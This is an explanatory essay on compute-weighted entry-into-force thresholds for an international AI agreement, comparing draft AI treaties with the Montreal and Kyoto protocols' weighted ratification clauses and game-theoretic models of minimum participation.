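# Compute-weighted ratification thresholds for an international AI agreement

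## What entry into force means and how AI treaty texts handle it

A compute-weighted ratification threshold would keep an international AI agreement from entering into force until the states that have ratified it together hold a set share of the world's AI computing power. The idea comes from environmental law, where the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took effect only once their members accounted for a large enough share of the relevant consumption or emissions. For the first binding AI treaty, entry into force depends only on the number of states that ratify, and no published draft appears to weight ratifications by computing power.

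### From signature to legal effect

A multilateral treaty becomes law in stages. Negotiators settle the text and adopt it. Governments then sign, which for most treaties signals support without committing the state to the treaty's obligations. A state later formally consents to those obligations by ratifying the treaty, which usually requires a domestic procedure. In the United States, for instance, the president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present have approved it. "Ratification" here also covers acceptance, approval and accession, which have the same legal effect; accession is the usual route for a state that never signed. The state then deposits a document recording its consent with the depositary, the state or organisation that receives ratifications and announces when they satisfy the treaty's conditions. Entry into force is the moment the treaty becomes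 legally binding, but only on the states that have ratified it, no matter how many do.

Years can pass between the first ratification and entry into force. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies how treaties work, covers this period. A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed.

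This gives an AI agreement little protection. If a treaty capped the size of training runs, a signatory that rushed through a run far above the cap before the treaty took effect would arguably breach Article 18, but one that kept buying chips and training models at its usual pace probably would not. The proviso about undue delay also matters for any demanding trigger, because if ratifications stall below the threshold for a decade, even states that ratified early can argue that they no longer have any duty.

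Under Article 24, a treaty enters into force in whatever manner and on whatever date its text provides or the negotiating states agree, so treaty law allows a threshold measured in chips. If the text is silent and the negotiators agree nothing else, the treaty takes effect only when every negotiating state has consented to be bound. Article 24 also makes the clauses on ratification, entry into force and the depositary's functions apply from the day the negotiators adopt the text, because those clauses have to operate before the treaty is in force. For a compute-weighted clause, somebody therefore has to establish each state's share of compute before the treaty's own institutions exist.

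There are three basic triggers, and drafters can combine them:

- Under a count threshold, a set number of states must ratify, each counting as one.
- Under a weighted threshold, the ratifying states must together hold at least a set share, written q, of some measured quantity.
- Under a list of named states, every state on the list must ratify, as with the 44 states that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lists.

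If sᵢ is state i's share of the world total and R is the set of states that have ratified, the weighted threshold is met when Σ sᵢ ≥ q, summed over the states in R, where q is the required share. If q is 50 percent, five states holding 12, 11, 10, 9 and 9 percent would bring the treaty into force, since their shares add up to 51 percent, but a hundred states holding 30 percent between them would not.

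### Compute as a quantity

"Compute" usually means the computing power used to build and run AI systems. It covers both an amount of arithmetic and the capacity of the hardware that does the arithmetic, which need different units. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a unit for each. It is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft measures arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a training run performs, and capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip that can perform 989 trillion operations per second at half precision (16-bit numbers).

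Running time links the number of chips to the total FLOP of a training run. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so a run of 10²² FLOP would take them roughly a week and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP about two years. Real runs take longer because chips rarely sustain full speed.

A weighted clause could use either installed compute or frontier training compute. Installed compute is the stock of working AI chips, whatever they are used for, and is most naturally measured in H100-equivalents. Frontier training compute is the computation spent on training the most capable models over some period, measured in FLOP. A country's shares of the two can differ widely. Suppose the world had only two states, one with a million H100-equivalents, all used to answer users' queries, and the other with 200,000, all used to train frontier models. The first state would hold 83 percent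 of installed compute and none of the frontier training compute.

Most AI treaty proposals already contain a compute threshold, but it determines which models the rules cover, whereas a ratification threshold determines when the rules begin to bind anyone. A treaty can have either without the other. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate any model whose training used more than a set amount of compute. The lowest threshold they report is 10²¹ FLOP, in a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation starts at 10²³ FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI proposes 10²⁵ FLOP.

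### The Council of Europe convention

The first binding international treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Article 30 sets a count threshold of five ratifications by signatories, at least three of which must be Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period. If the last ratification needed arrived on 10 January 2027, for example, the waiting period would end on 10 April and the convention would enter into force on 1 May. To apply this rule, the depositary, who is the organisation's Secretary General, needs only a list of ratifications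 and a list of members.

The convention is not close to entering into force. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page listed 21 signatories and one ratification, which the European Union deposited on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. Four more signatories have to ratify, including at least three member states.

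Fifteen member states have signed, including Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino. Ratification by those four alone could complete the requirements for entry into force. The United States has also signed, but its ratification would contribute slightly less than San Marino's, which would also count toward the required number of member states.

China's ratification could not count toward the convention's entry into force. Article 30 opens the convention for signature only to member states, the EU and the non-member states that took part in drafting it. The Council of Europe's list of those participants includes Canada, Japan, Costa Rica and Peru, but not China. A country that took no part can join only after entry into force, and only if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite it. The problem would be worse under a compute-weighted threshold. If a state with a large share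 of the world's compute has no right to ratify, its share still counts in the total, and the other states have to reach q without it.

Five ratifications may still be a reasonable trigger for this convention, because its obligations mostly concern how governments and companies treat people when they use AI, and a state can meet them whether or not its rivals do. The convention also excludes national defence and most research and development. But a count of five is a poor measure of how far the treaty will reach. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study from the Berlin policy institute GPPi, concluded that the convention's future value depends partly on ratifications from outside Europe, which Article 30 does not require.

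### Drafts of stricter agreements

Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that would restrict AI development directly, and for these it matters much more which states ratify. Miotti and Wasil's draft, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those between 10²¹ and 10²⁴. It counts 32-bit operations, while the MIRI draft uses 16-bit operations as its baseline, so the same figure may not mean the same amount of computation in both drafts. The treaty would be open to every state and would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it. For a state that ratified later, it would take effect 30 days after that state deposited its instrument of ratification.

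Two countries without a single large data centre could therefore bring the treaty into force, even though neither could do what it bans. An argument for this low threshold is that later joiners would find a working treaty, since entry into force would start the draft's yearly review conferences and oblige the parties to negotiate towards an international agency. But a country with a serious AI industry would have to accept the ban as soon as it joined, and the second-ratification rule would give it no assurance that its competitors would ever do the same.

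Neither version of MIRI's draft treaty has an article on entry into force. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an international agency with a 15-seat council, including five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The version by Scher and colleagues replaces this council with a smaller one that initially consists of the United States and China. Both versions would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities.

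Both versions also tie provisions to the date of entry into force but never fix that date. Parties have 120 days from then to inventory and consolidate their chips, and the first review conference comes after three years. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to any further training of models that predate entry into force. The omission may well be deliberate, or at least unimportant to the drafters, who offer the text as an illustration and expect negotiators to rewrite it. If negotiators also left the date open, the default rule in Article 24 of the Vienna Convention would apply, and every state that took part in the negotiations would have to ratify. That would mean two ratifications after talks between Washington and Beijing alone, but more than 190 after a conference of the whole UN membership, where any one state could hold up the agreement by not ratifying.

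The later version implies that the United States and China must both join, although its operative text does not list them as required parties. Its council adopts decisions only by consensus, and any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. These procedures could not work if either country were missing. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that no agreement would be viable unless both were party to it.

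Scholefield and colleagues also write that their proposed treaty, under which national AI safety institutes could have risky development paused, would need the United States and China as parties to be effective. The provisions they recommend cover audits, reporting and verification, but none would prevent the treaty from entering into force without those two countries. A weighted threshold is one way to require both without naming them. It would work only if each had a share so large that the rest of the world could not reach q without it, which depends on what the clause weighs and how much of it each country has.

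Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt. They also cite a late-2025 statement in which tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be done safely, and strong public support.

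## How the Montreal and Kyoto protocols weighted ratifications

The Montreal and Kyoto protocols each set a minimum number of ratifications and a weighted threshold, without naming states that must ratify. The weights made each protocol much harder to bring into force without a few large countries than without any of the others. Montreal required a larger weighted share than Kyoto, but it entered into force less than sixteen months after adoption, while Kyoto took more than seven years.

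### The Montreal clause

Delegates adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons, two groups of industrial chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Article 16 of the original text, which the British government printed as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), sets three conditions:

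- At least eleven states or regional economic organisations have ratified.
- Together they represent at least two-thirds of estimated global consumption of the controlled substances in 1986.
- The parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, has the twenty ratifications it needs for its own entry into force.

If ratifying states met all three conditions by 1 January 1989, the protocol would take effect on that day. Otherwise, it would take effect 90 days after they met the last condition. The only relevant regional organisation was the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union. To prevent double counting, Article 16 excludes the EEC's own ratification wherever its members have already ratified.

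The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100,000 tonnes of CFCs, imports 5,000 and exports 40,000 consumes 65,000. Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out, so total consumption equals total production. Weighting by consumption instead of production therefore changes only each country's share of the total. In this example, it shifts the weight of the 40,000 exported tonnes from the exporter to the buyers.

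The Montreal Protocol's limits account for how much ozone each chemical destroys. Article 3 multiplies each tonne by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which is 1 for CFC-11 and 10 for halon-1301, but only for the control measures and the special rules for developing countries. Article 16, which sets the ratification threshold, refers to consumption without this weighting, so a tonne of halon-1301 apparently counted the same as a tonne of CFC-11. A treaty can evidently use a cruder measure for its ratification threshold than for its limits.

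### From 60 percent of production to two-thirds of consumption

Two months before the conference, negotiators had not agreed on what share ratifying states must represent, or whether to measure it by production alone. The United Nations Environment Programme's (UNEP) *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987) required nine ratifications by states representing at least 60 percent of 1986 global production. Both numbers were in square brackets, which usually mark points still under negotiation. Production was probably easier to measure. According to a footnote, UNEP's executive director had asked governments to estimate their imports, and the conference could add a percentage of imports to the test if enough data arrived. Elsewhere in the draft, the lawyers doubted that anyone would have global consumption figures, because states outside the protocol might not supply them. The final text avoids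 this problem by using *estimated* global consumption.

About a week before the signing, the United States proposed a much higher threshold. According to *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*, in the Los Angeles Times, the proposal would have given a potential veto to any country producing at least 10 percent of the world's CFCs, which implies a threshold of about 90 percent. Japan and the Soviet Union would both have qualified. Under the existing draft, countries could block the treaty only if together they accounted for 40 percent of production.

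American officials did not want their industries to lose ground to competitors in countries outside the treaty. An Environmental Protection Agency official added that Washington expected every major country to join anyway, and so considered the veto more symbolic than real. The Soviet Union supported the proposal. Canada, France, Australia, New Zealand and several Scandinavian countries opposed it, and the head of New Zealand's delegation, Tom Clarkson, compared it to "basing votes at the International Whaling Commission on the size of your catch."

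Clarkson's complaint applies to any weighted threshold, including one based on compute, because the states that do most of what a treaty restricts get the most say over whether the restriction takes effect. The counterargument is that a treaty without those states restricts little and puts its members at a disadvantage. The US State Department gave roughly this justification after the conference, when Sofaer and Negroponte (1987) wrote in *Transmittal to the Senate of the Montreal Protocol* that Article 16 was meant to make the protocol effective and to share the economic burden of the controls fairly.

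The conference settled on two-thirds, presumably as a compromise. This was higher than the 60 percent in the draft but low enough that neither Japan nor the Soviet Union could block the protocol alone. The American figure of 90 percent of consumption would have delayed the protocol, since its members accounted for 83 percent of estimated consumption when it took effect on 1 January 1989.

Sofaer and Negroponte put the United States and the European Community at about 30 percent of global consumption each, and concluded that ratification by both was "in effect a prerequisite". Strictly, the two-thirds threshold required at least one of them to ratify, but not both. If both stayed out, the rest of the world would hold only 40 percent of consumption. If only the United States stayed out, the others would hold 70 percent, but states accounting for more than 95 percent of that share, including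 the Soviet Union, Japan and many developing countries, would have had to ratify in time for the start date. A large state can therefore be nearly indispensable without holding a veto. Because the shares were rough estimates, and an American share of 34 percent would have been a true veto, the difference may not matter much to negotiators.

### Estimating the shares and reaching the threshold

UNEP had to determine each country's consumption before the protocol's reporting rules bound anyone, so it relied on voluntary reports and deadlines, according to its *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1989). In May and June 1988 the executive director wrote to every country that had not reported, enclosed UNEP's estimate and asked the government to confirm it. If a government did not object by 30 August, UNEP would treat the estimate as correct. By the end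 of the year 70 countries and the EEC had reported, and UNEP used estimates for the rest. World consumption for 1986 came to about 1,140,000 tonnes, which put the threshold at 760,000 tonnes.

Treating silence as agreement was a practical way to finish a global table within months. It was also fairly safe, because most countries that had not reported were probably small consumers. Industrialised countries accounted for 90 percent of consumption in 1987, according to an oral history published by ADST, a US association that records diplomats' recollections. A wrong estimate for a country with a tenth of one percent of consumption could hardly have changed the outcome.

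The ratification dates printed by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office show that the weighted threshold was the hardest condition to meet. The United States ratified on 21 April 1988, Japan on 30 September and the Soviet Union on 10 November. Eleven states had ratified by 17 October, and the Vienna Convention had entered into force on 22 September, 90 days after Uganda deposited the twentieth ratification. The weighted threshold still depended on Europe. Denmark, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, West Germany and the EEC ratified on 16 December, and France, Greece and Belgium followed before the end of the month. The final total was 83 percent of global consumption, of which the Community accounted for about 30 points, so the states that had ratified before 16 December cannot have accounted for much more than half. The European ratifications brought the total above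 two-thirds about two weeks before the deadline.

UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) records that the Danish delegate at the Montreal conference, speaking for the European Community, promised that all its members would ratify the Vienna Convention as soon as possible so that the protocol could enter into force on 1 January 1989. The fixed date gave governments a common deadline, and a state that ratified early did not have to start complying before its competitors.

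Holdouts would have gained little by waiting, because the Montreal Protocol scheduled its 20 percent cut in CFC consumption for the year beginning 1 July 1993 and its 50 percent cut for the year beginning 1 July 1998, regardless of when it entered into force. Only the initial freeze on consumption would have been delayed, as Sofaer and Negroponte noted in their report. If every deadline had run from entry into force, each month of delay would have postponed all the limits by a month for everyone.

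### Consumption weights in later votes

Montreal also used consumption to weigh votes once the protocol was in force. Under Article 2, the cut to 50 percent would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of the parties' total consumption, decided otherwise. To tighten or loosen the limits on substances already covered, the parties would first seek consensus. Failing that, they could decide by a two-thirds majority representing at least half of their total consumption, and the result would bind every party, including those that voted against it.

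These votes weighted each party by its share of the parties' total consumption, whereas Article 16 used world consumption. This avoided the need for data from non-parties, but each new party diluted the weights of the others. The weights applied only to some decisions. Adding a new substance to the list, for example, required a two-thirds majority with no consumption test.

A state with a large share kept its influence after the protocol took effect. If the United States had held 30 percent of the world total and the parties together 83 percent, its share among the parties would have been about 36 percent, enough to stop the others from cancelling the 50 percent cut. This protected the stricter policy, since the cut went ahead unless a very broad coalition opposed it. In an AI agreement, weighted votes would make the ratification formula matter more, because states would be negotiating over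 permanent voting power as well as the condition for entry into force.

### The Kyoto clause and its table

The Kyoto Protocol of 11 December 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries. Article 25 required ratification by at least 55 parties to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). These had to include Annex I parties that accounted for at least 55 percent of that group's total carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Annex I is the convention's list of industrialised countries, among them Russia and other former communist states. The protocol would enter into force 90 days after these conditions were met. The Paris Agreement of 2015 also required 55 parties and 55 percent of emissions, but measured the percentage against global emissions.

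Developing countries could help to meet the count of 55 but had no weight in the percentage, probably because they had few obligations under Kyoto. In the Berlin Mandate, which launched the negotiations, governments had agreed that the process would introduce no new commitments for countries outside Annex I. If the percentage had been based on global emissions, China's ratification in August 2002 would have moved the treaty closer to entry into force even though China had no emissions target. Because the negotiators left such countries out, the percentage measured how much of the restricted activity the ratifying states controlled.

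American opponents objected mainly to the same exemption. In July 1997, before the text was final, the US Senate unanimously resolved that the United States should not join an agreement without binding targets for developing nations, according to the encyclopedia entry *Kyoto Protocol* (2018). The Clinton administration signed the protocol in November 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate.

The UNFCCC conference report contains an official table of shares for the purposes of Article 25. Sorted by size, with emissions in thousands of tonnes and the ratification dates from the UN's record, it reads:

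| Party | CO₂ emissions in 1990 | Share (%) | Ratified |
| --- | ---: | ---: | --- |
| United States | 4,957,022 | 36.1 | never |
| Russia | 2,388,720 | 17.4 | 18 Nov 2004 |
| Japan | 1,173,360 | 8.5 | 4 Jun 2002 |
| Germany | 1,012,443 | 7.4 | 31 May 2002 |
| United Kingdom | 584,078 | 4.3 | 31 May 2002 |
| Canada | 457,441 | 3.3 | 17 Dec 2002 |
| Italy | 428,941 | 3.1 | 31 May 2002 |
| Poland | 414,930 | 3.0 | 13 Dec 2002 |
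| France | 366,536 | 2.7 | 31 May 2002 |
| Australia | 288,965 | 2.1 | 12 Dec 2007 |
| Spain | 260,654 | 1.9 | 31 May 2002 |
| Romania | 171,103 | 1.2 | 19 Mar 2001 |
| Czech Republic | 169,514 | 1.2 | 15 Nov 2001 |
| Netherlands | 167,600 | 1.2 | 31 May 2002 |
| Belgium | 113,405 | 0.8 | 31 May 2002 |
| Bulgaria | 82,990 | 0.6 | 15 Aug 2002 |
| Greece | 82,100 | 0.6 | 31 May 2002 |
| Hungary | 71,673 | 0.5 | 21 Aug 2002 |
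| Sweden | 61,256 | 0.4 | 31 May 2002 |
| Austria | 59,200 | 0.4 | 31 May 2002 |
| Slovakia | 58,278 | 0.4 | 31 May 2002 |
| Finland | 53,900 | 0.4 | 31 May 2002 |
| Denmark | 52,100 | 0.4 | 31 May 2002 |
| Switzerland | 43,600 | 0.3 | 9 Jul 2003 |
| Portugal | 42,148 | 0.3 | 31 May 2002 |
| Estonia | 37,797 | 0.3 | 14 Oct 2002 |
| Norway | 35,533 | 0.3 | 30 May 2002 |
| Ireland | 30,719 | 0.2 | 31 May 2002 |
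| New Zealand | 25,530 | 0.2 | 19 Dec 2002 |
| Latvia | 22,976 | 0.2 | 5 Jul 2002 |
| Luxembourg | 11,343 | 0.1 | 31 May 2002 |
| Iceland | 2,172 | 0.0 | 23 May 2002 |
| Liechtenstein | 208 | 0.0 | 3 Dec 2004 |
| Monaco | 71 | 0.0 | 27 Feb 2006 |
| **Total** | **13,728,306** | **100.0** | |

The figures exclude forests and other land use, because countries reported those in different ways. They also cover only the 34 Annex I parties that had submitted a first national report by the day the protocol was adopted. Ukraine, Lithuania and Slovenia had emissions targets under Kyoto but do not appear in the table, so their ratifications counted towards the 55 states but not the 55 percent. A table hosted by Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, puts Ukraine's 1990 emissions at 700,107 thousand tonnes, more than the United Kingdom's.

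### Who could block Kyoto

The United States had by far the largest share but no veto, because the other countries in the table together held 63.9 percent, well above Kyoto's 55 percent threshold. Any threshold above 63.9 percent, such as Montreal's two-thirds, would have given the United States a veto.

An American refusal nevertheless made everyone else more important, because the rest had only 8.9 percentage points to spare. Russia's 17.4 percent was now indispensable. Japan's 8.5 percent was not, though only just. Australia's refusal cut the margin to 6.8 points, which turned Japan into a veto holder. The following table gives the share that the remaining countries could still reach if one more large emitter had also stayed out:

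| Already outside | All others ratify | All but Germany | All but Japan | All but Russia |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| United States | 63.9% | 56.5% | 55.3% | 46.5% |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | 54.4% | 53.2% | 44.4% |

Once Australia is out, Germany, with 7.4 percent, passes the same test as Japan and Russia. Historical accounts tend to leave it off the list of countries with a veto, presumably because nobody doubted that it would ratify, and a veto gives a country bargaining power only if others believe it might refuse.

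Japan's position also shows that a formal veto may add little. If only the United States and Japan had stayed out, the other countries could still have reached 55.3 percent. But the refusal of one more country with emissions as large as Denmark's would then have kept the treaty from entering into force, so no government could safely have planned to do without Japan.

Ukraine's missing data gave Japan and Germany a veto. If the table had included Ukraine's 700.1 million tonnes, the total would have risen to 14.4 billion tonnes, and the countries other than the United States, Australia and Japan could have reached 55.5 percent between them. Neither Japan nor Germany would then have had a veto. Russia still would have had one, because the countries other than Russia, the United States and Australia could have reached only 47.1 percent. A late national report thus changed which states could block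 a global treaty, which is a reason to look closely at gaps in any table of national compute.

### From the American refusal to Russian ratification

When President George W. Bush's administration rejected the protocol in March 2001, few countries with any weight had ratified it. The count threshold was easier to meet. The *List of Kyoto Protocol signatories* notes that Iceland became the 55th state to ratify on 23 May 2002. Only three of those 55 states, Romania, the Czech Republic and Iceland, appear in the official table, and together they accounted for 2.5 percent of the emissions.

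The percentage then rose quickly. Norway ratified on 30 May. The fifteen members of the European Union ratified together on 31 May, adding 24.2 points. The EU deposited its own ratification the same day, but it did not count separately. Slovakia also ratified that day, and Japan's ratification on 4 June brought the total to 36.0 percent. Poland, Canada and New Zealand helped raise it to 44.1 percent by the end of 2002. Switzerland's ratification in July 2003 brought it to 44.4 percent, where it stayed for sixteen months.

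Only Russia or the United States could close the remaining gap of 10.6 percentage points, since ratification by Australia, Liechtenstein and Monaco together would have raised the total only to 46.5 percent. Russia knew that its ratification alone would bring the protocol into force. Its share was as high as 17.4 percent only because the clause used emissions from 1990, before Soviet industry collapsed.

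Other governments made two sets of concessions that may have helped to win over the states they needed. The first concerned forests, which negotiators call carbon sinks because they absorb carbon dioxide. At Bonn in July 2001, four months after the American rejection, governments agreed to let countries count some of this absorption towards their targets, up to a limit. Japan's limit for managed forests was 13 million tonnes of carbon a year, or about 48 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is roughly 4 percent of Japan's emissions in the official table, and its required cut was 6 percent. At Marrakesh in November 2001, governments raised Russia's limit from about 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon.

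The sinks agreement probably mattered more to Japan, which faced a costly target and ratified within a year. Russia only had to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and they were already far below it, so the forest allowance merely added to a surplus that it could sell to other countries. Even with the larger allowance, Russia waited three more years to ratify.

The other concession came from the European Union, which was negotiating its terms for supporting Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. They reached a deal in May 2004, and President Vladimir Putin said publicly that the EU's flexibility would help Russia's attitude to Kyoto. Russia's parliament approved the protocol that autumn, and Russia deposited its ratification on 18 November. This sequence suggests that the trade deal explains the timing of Russia's ratification better than the concession on forests does. It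 is weaker evidence for why Russia ratified at all, because Russia also stood to earn money from its surplus emissions permits. Those permits had become less valuable without the United States, which would probably have been the largest buyer, and this gave Russia another reason to seek compensation elsewhere.

Russia's ratification took the total to 61.8 percent, and the protocol entered into force 90 days later, on 16 February 2005.

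### How much of the delay the clauses explain

Montreal took fifteen and a half months to go from adoption to entry into force, while Kyoto took seven years and two months. The weighted thresholds do not explain most of the difference. If anything, they would have made Montreal slower, because it required two-thirds of a global total, while Kyoto required 55 percent of a total that included only industrialised countries.

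The ratification dates allow a rough estimate of how long each weighted condition delayed entry into force. The Montreal Protocol had eleven ratifications by October 1988 but would have had to wait until 1 January 1989 even without the consumption test, so the test added no delay. If Kyoto had required only 55 ratifications, Iceland's would have brought it into force on 21 August 2002. The emissions test therefore added about two and a half years. The other four and a half years or so passed before 55 states had ratified, which had little to do with weights. Governments were still negotiating important rules, including those on forests and emissions trading, until late 2001.

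This estimate assumes that states would have ratified on the same dates under a simpler clause, but they might have ratified earlier or later. Some European states and Japan might have hesitated to ratify a treaty that could bind them without any other large emitter. Russia might have ratified sooner, or not at all, if its ratification had mattered less to the EU.

The wait did not postpone the main targets in either case. Kyoto's emissions limits applied to the years 2008 to 2012 regardless of when the protocol took effect, and Montreal's main cuts also had fixed dates. But Kyoto's wait of two and a half years left governments and companies unsure until late 2004 whether its limits would ever become law.

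The attitude of the largest state explains more of the contrast. The United States led the effort to control CFCs, having banned their non-essential use in aerosols in 1978, and The Foreign Service Journal (2010) counts this early leadership among the main reasons for Montreal's success. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later told a Senate committee that the Senate had approved the protocol unanimously (Benedick, 2005). When it came to Kyoto, the Senate was just as united against a treaty without targets for developing countries. An entry-into-force clause can make a reluctant state's ratification unnecessary, as Kyoto's did for the United States, or delay the treaty until that state ratifies, as Kyoto's did with Russia, but it gives the state no reason to want the treaty.

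Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol did supply such a reason. Within a year of entry into force, every party had to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-parties. Bans on products containing them would come later, and a non-party was exempt only if the parties found that it was complying anyway. According to the encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol*, these rules encouraged wide participation, partly because countries that made no CFCs would lose their supply if they stayed out. The rules also kept companies from moving production to non-parties and exporting back to parties. Once the threshold was within reach, a government that did not ratify could expect to lose trade. Under Kyoto, a country that stayed out kept its access to members' markets and had no emissions limit.

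## Why a treaty would wait for a minimum share of compute

A country that stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol still received whatever climate benefit other countries' emissions cuts produced, without having to cut its own. Economists call a benefit that reaches everyone, whether or not they contribute, a public good, and they call enjoying it without contributing free-riding. Limits on dangerous AI development would raise the same problem, because only the states that accepted them would have to restrict their development, while every state would share in the safety. One response is what economists call a minimum participation clause, a rule that suspends a treaty's obligations until enough states have joined.

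### When restraint pays

Suppose a state loses c by accepting a limit, and each state that accepts gives every state, itself included, a benefit b. If s states accept, each of them gains bs − c and every other state gains bs. Restraint is a collective problem when b is less than c but nb is more than c, where n is the number of states. No state would then restrain itself alone, though all would be better off if every state did. A participant does better than it would without a treaty only if bs exceeds c, so more than c/b states must take part.

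*The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008) uses an example with ten players. Each participant bears a cost (c) of 7 and receives a benefit (b) of 3 for every participant, including itself. The ratio c/b is 2.33, so restraint is worthwhile only if at least three take part. One participant alone loses 4, two lose 1 each, three gain 2 each, and all ten would gain 23 each.

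If the treaty bound each state on the day it ratified, the first two would be worse off until a third joined, and each might prefer to let others go first. A clause that sets the minimum at three removes that risk, because no state is bound until there are enough members for each to benefit. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, likewise treats minimum participation rules as a way to deal with uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate.

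The clause also affects a state's incentive to leave. If a state quits a group of ten and the other nine carry on, it saves 7 and loses only 3, and the same is true of any group larger than the minimum of three. But if one of exactly three members quits, the treaty's obligations lapse for the other two, so the quitter saves 7 and loses 9.

A minimum of three is therefore stable, but it achieves little. The three members gain 2 each and the seven outsiders gain 9 each, for a total of 69, whereas full participation would produce 230. If the minimum is ten, each state must choose between a gain of 23 and nothing, and no state can free-ride. In *Modesty pays*, Finus (2004) observes that the standard economic model predicts small agreements and so cannot explain one as widely joined as the Montreal Protocol. He lists minimum participation clauses among the modifications to the model.

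### From a number of states to a share of compute

Real states differ in how much they would give up by joining and how much their restraint is worth to others. Suppose five states hold all the world's AI compute. A state that joins loses 1 unit for each percentage point of world compute it holds, and every state gains 0.6 units for each percentage point the treaty covers, no matter who holds it.

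| State | Share of compute (%) | Coverage it needs to break even (%) | Its gain if all five join | Its gain if only it stays out |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| A | 40 | 66.7 | 20 | 36 |
| B | 25 | 41.7 | 35 | 45 |
| C | 15 | 25.0 | 45 | 51 |
| D | 10 | 16.7 | 50 | 54 |
| E | 10 | 16.7 | 50 | 54 |

A count threshold of three ratifications would let C, D and E start the treaty with 35 percent of compute covered. A weighted threshold of 60 percent would require more coverage, but A could still stay out, because the other four hold exactly 60 percent. A would gain 36 by staying out while the others restrain themselves, and only 20 by joining.

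If the threshold is above 60 percent, the treaty cannot start without A. If A expects the others to ratify, it gets 20 units by joining and nothing by staying out, so it should join. But a threshold of 61 percent would not fully protect A, because A and B together hold 65 percent and could start the treaty by themselves, and A would then lose 1 unit. With a threshold of 67 percent or higher, no state would lose by the treaty in any group large enough to start it.

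This assumes that the others really would wait. If A refused, B, C, D and E would still gain by going ahead without it, and they could agree on a new treaty with a lower threshold. If A expects them to do that, it has a reason to hold out. The threshold thus puts pressure on a large state only as long as the others are willing to go without an agreement, and governments that are seriously worried about AI may find that difficult.

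The example also makes every percentage point equally valuable, which is probably wrong for AI. A single percentage doesn't show who has the compute outside a treaty or how they use it. If the remaining 20 percent were scattered over a hundred countries, it might hardly matter. If one country had all of it and used it to train frontier models, the members might see little point in holding back.

### Why states would agree to a high minimum

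Countries may agree to a minimum even though a government that hopes to free-ride seems to have no reason to accept a clause that makes free-riding harder. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, modeled this choice by having countries first settle the minimum and then decide whether to sign. In the version they published in 2009, countries choose a binding minimum, and it increases participation.

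McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, give a simple version of the reasoning. If all n states are alike and none knows whether it will be in an agreement of s members, each has an s/n chance of membership. Each member adds a benefit b for every state and bears a cost c, so a state's expected gain is bs − c(s/n), or s(b − c/n). This grows with every added member as long as nb exceeds c. With ten states, a benefit of 3 and a cost of 7, the expected gain is 6.9 for an agreement of three and 23 for an agreement of ten, so even a selfish state would vote for the higher minimum.

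Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2014), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, found that when countries are unequal, requiring all of them to join would be efficient. In some of the outcomes they derived, however, the rule lets at least one country free-ride, which can happen when a country has bargaining power in negotiating the rule. Governments negotiating a compute treaty would know roughly who has the chips, so the danger is that a large holder argues for a threshold low enough for the others to reach without it.

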